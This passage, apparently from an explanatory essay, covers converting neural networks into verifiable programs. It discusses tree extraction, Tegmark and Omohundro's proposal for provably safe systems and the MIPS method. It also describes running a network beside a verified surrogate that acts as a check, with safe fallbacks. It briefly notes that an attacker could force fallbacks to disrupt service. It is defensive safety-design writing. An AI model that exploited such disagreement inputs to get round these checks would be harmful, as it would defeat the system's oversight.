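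Even when a simple model is good enough, it isn't obvious whether to train it on the data or extract it from a network. In Eshbaugh's experiment with medical costs, a linear model trained on the data beat one trained to imitate the network, which supports Rudin's view. Bastani and colleagues found the reverse on a task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. A three-node tree extracted from a network reached the maximum reward of 200, while an earlier method that trained trees without using a network reached 104.3 after 200,000 attempts. Extraction may be more useful in control problems because nobody has a list of correct moves to train on, and a trained network can provide one.

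### Turning networks into verified programs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying the same idea to the most powerful AI systems. They would use neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then convert the results into ordinary code with a proof that it meets a specification. Computers would not run powerful programs without such a proof. Checking a proof takes little computation even if finding it was hard, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote it. They call this the only path to guaranteed safety.

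*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a small version of the conversion step. MIPS trains a recurrent network on a task, simplifies the network, and looks for a pattern in its internal values. When the task was adding two binary numbers, these values formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carried digit. MIPS replaces each cluster with two bits, lists how the bits change at each step, and searches for the shortest formulas that produce this list. The result is a short Python program.

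MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, did not. A task counted as solved if the program was fully accurate on it, but Michaud and colleagues did not prove that the program matched the network on every input. This matters little for Tegmark and Omohundro's purpose, because the program would replace the network and need its own proof anyway. The failures are more informative, because the benchmark included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, yet MIPS found no correct program for 30 of them.

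Some tasks may have no short program at all. MIPS was tested on simple operations on lists of numbers, which people already knew how to program, so its success is weak evidence about translation or conversation. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say that the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. If most of that mess is an accident of training, conversion could remove it. If it consists of millions of facts and exceptions that the model needs, a program of similar ability would have to contain them too, and it would be about as hard to verify. (Somani's verified circuit came from a model that he had altered to make the proof manageable.)

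A proof is also limited to what its specification states. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody should get into a computer without valid credentials, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems like this. It is much harder to specify what makes an answer helpful.

### Running both models

An engineer who wants to keep the network can run it alongside a verified surrogate and compare their answers on each input. The system uses the answer if they match and otherwise takes a safe fallback action, such as refusing the request or asking a person.

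With this arrangement, every answer the system uses is also the surrogate's answer. If the surrogate provably never lets a stranger in, the combined system never does either, as long as the fallback is safe and the comparison works. The disagreement probability p is now the rate of fallbacks rather than a bound on violations. With p at 0.1%, 10 million uses would cause about 10,000 refusals or requests for help, but no violations of the rule. The guarantee also holds under distribution shift if the proof covers the new inputs, although fallbacks may become much more common.

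The surrogate alone would give the same guarantee with less computation. The network is worth adding if it helps catch mistakes that the proof doesn't cover. For example, a tree that never admits strangers may still turn away people who have permission, and disagreements with the network would alert a person to some of these cases.

If the system falls back on the network's answer instead, the guarantee does not cover the cases where the models differ. An engineer who wants to use more of the network's answers can check them against the rule directly. For instance, a network that controls a heater could choose any temperature below a fixed limit, without having to match a surrogate. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a demanding version, in which an AI system must supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

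Falling back is harder in the middle of a long run. A program that controls access to files can refuse a request, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the engineer also has to prove that the fallback is safe from every state in which a disagreement might occur. If the models disagreed with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of other steps, they would trigger the fallback in most runs of 1,000 steps. An attacker who knows an input on which the models differ could trigger it at will, which might put the system out of service.
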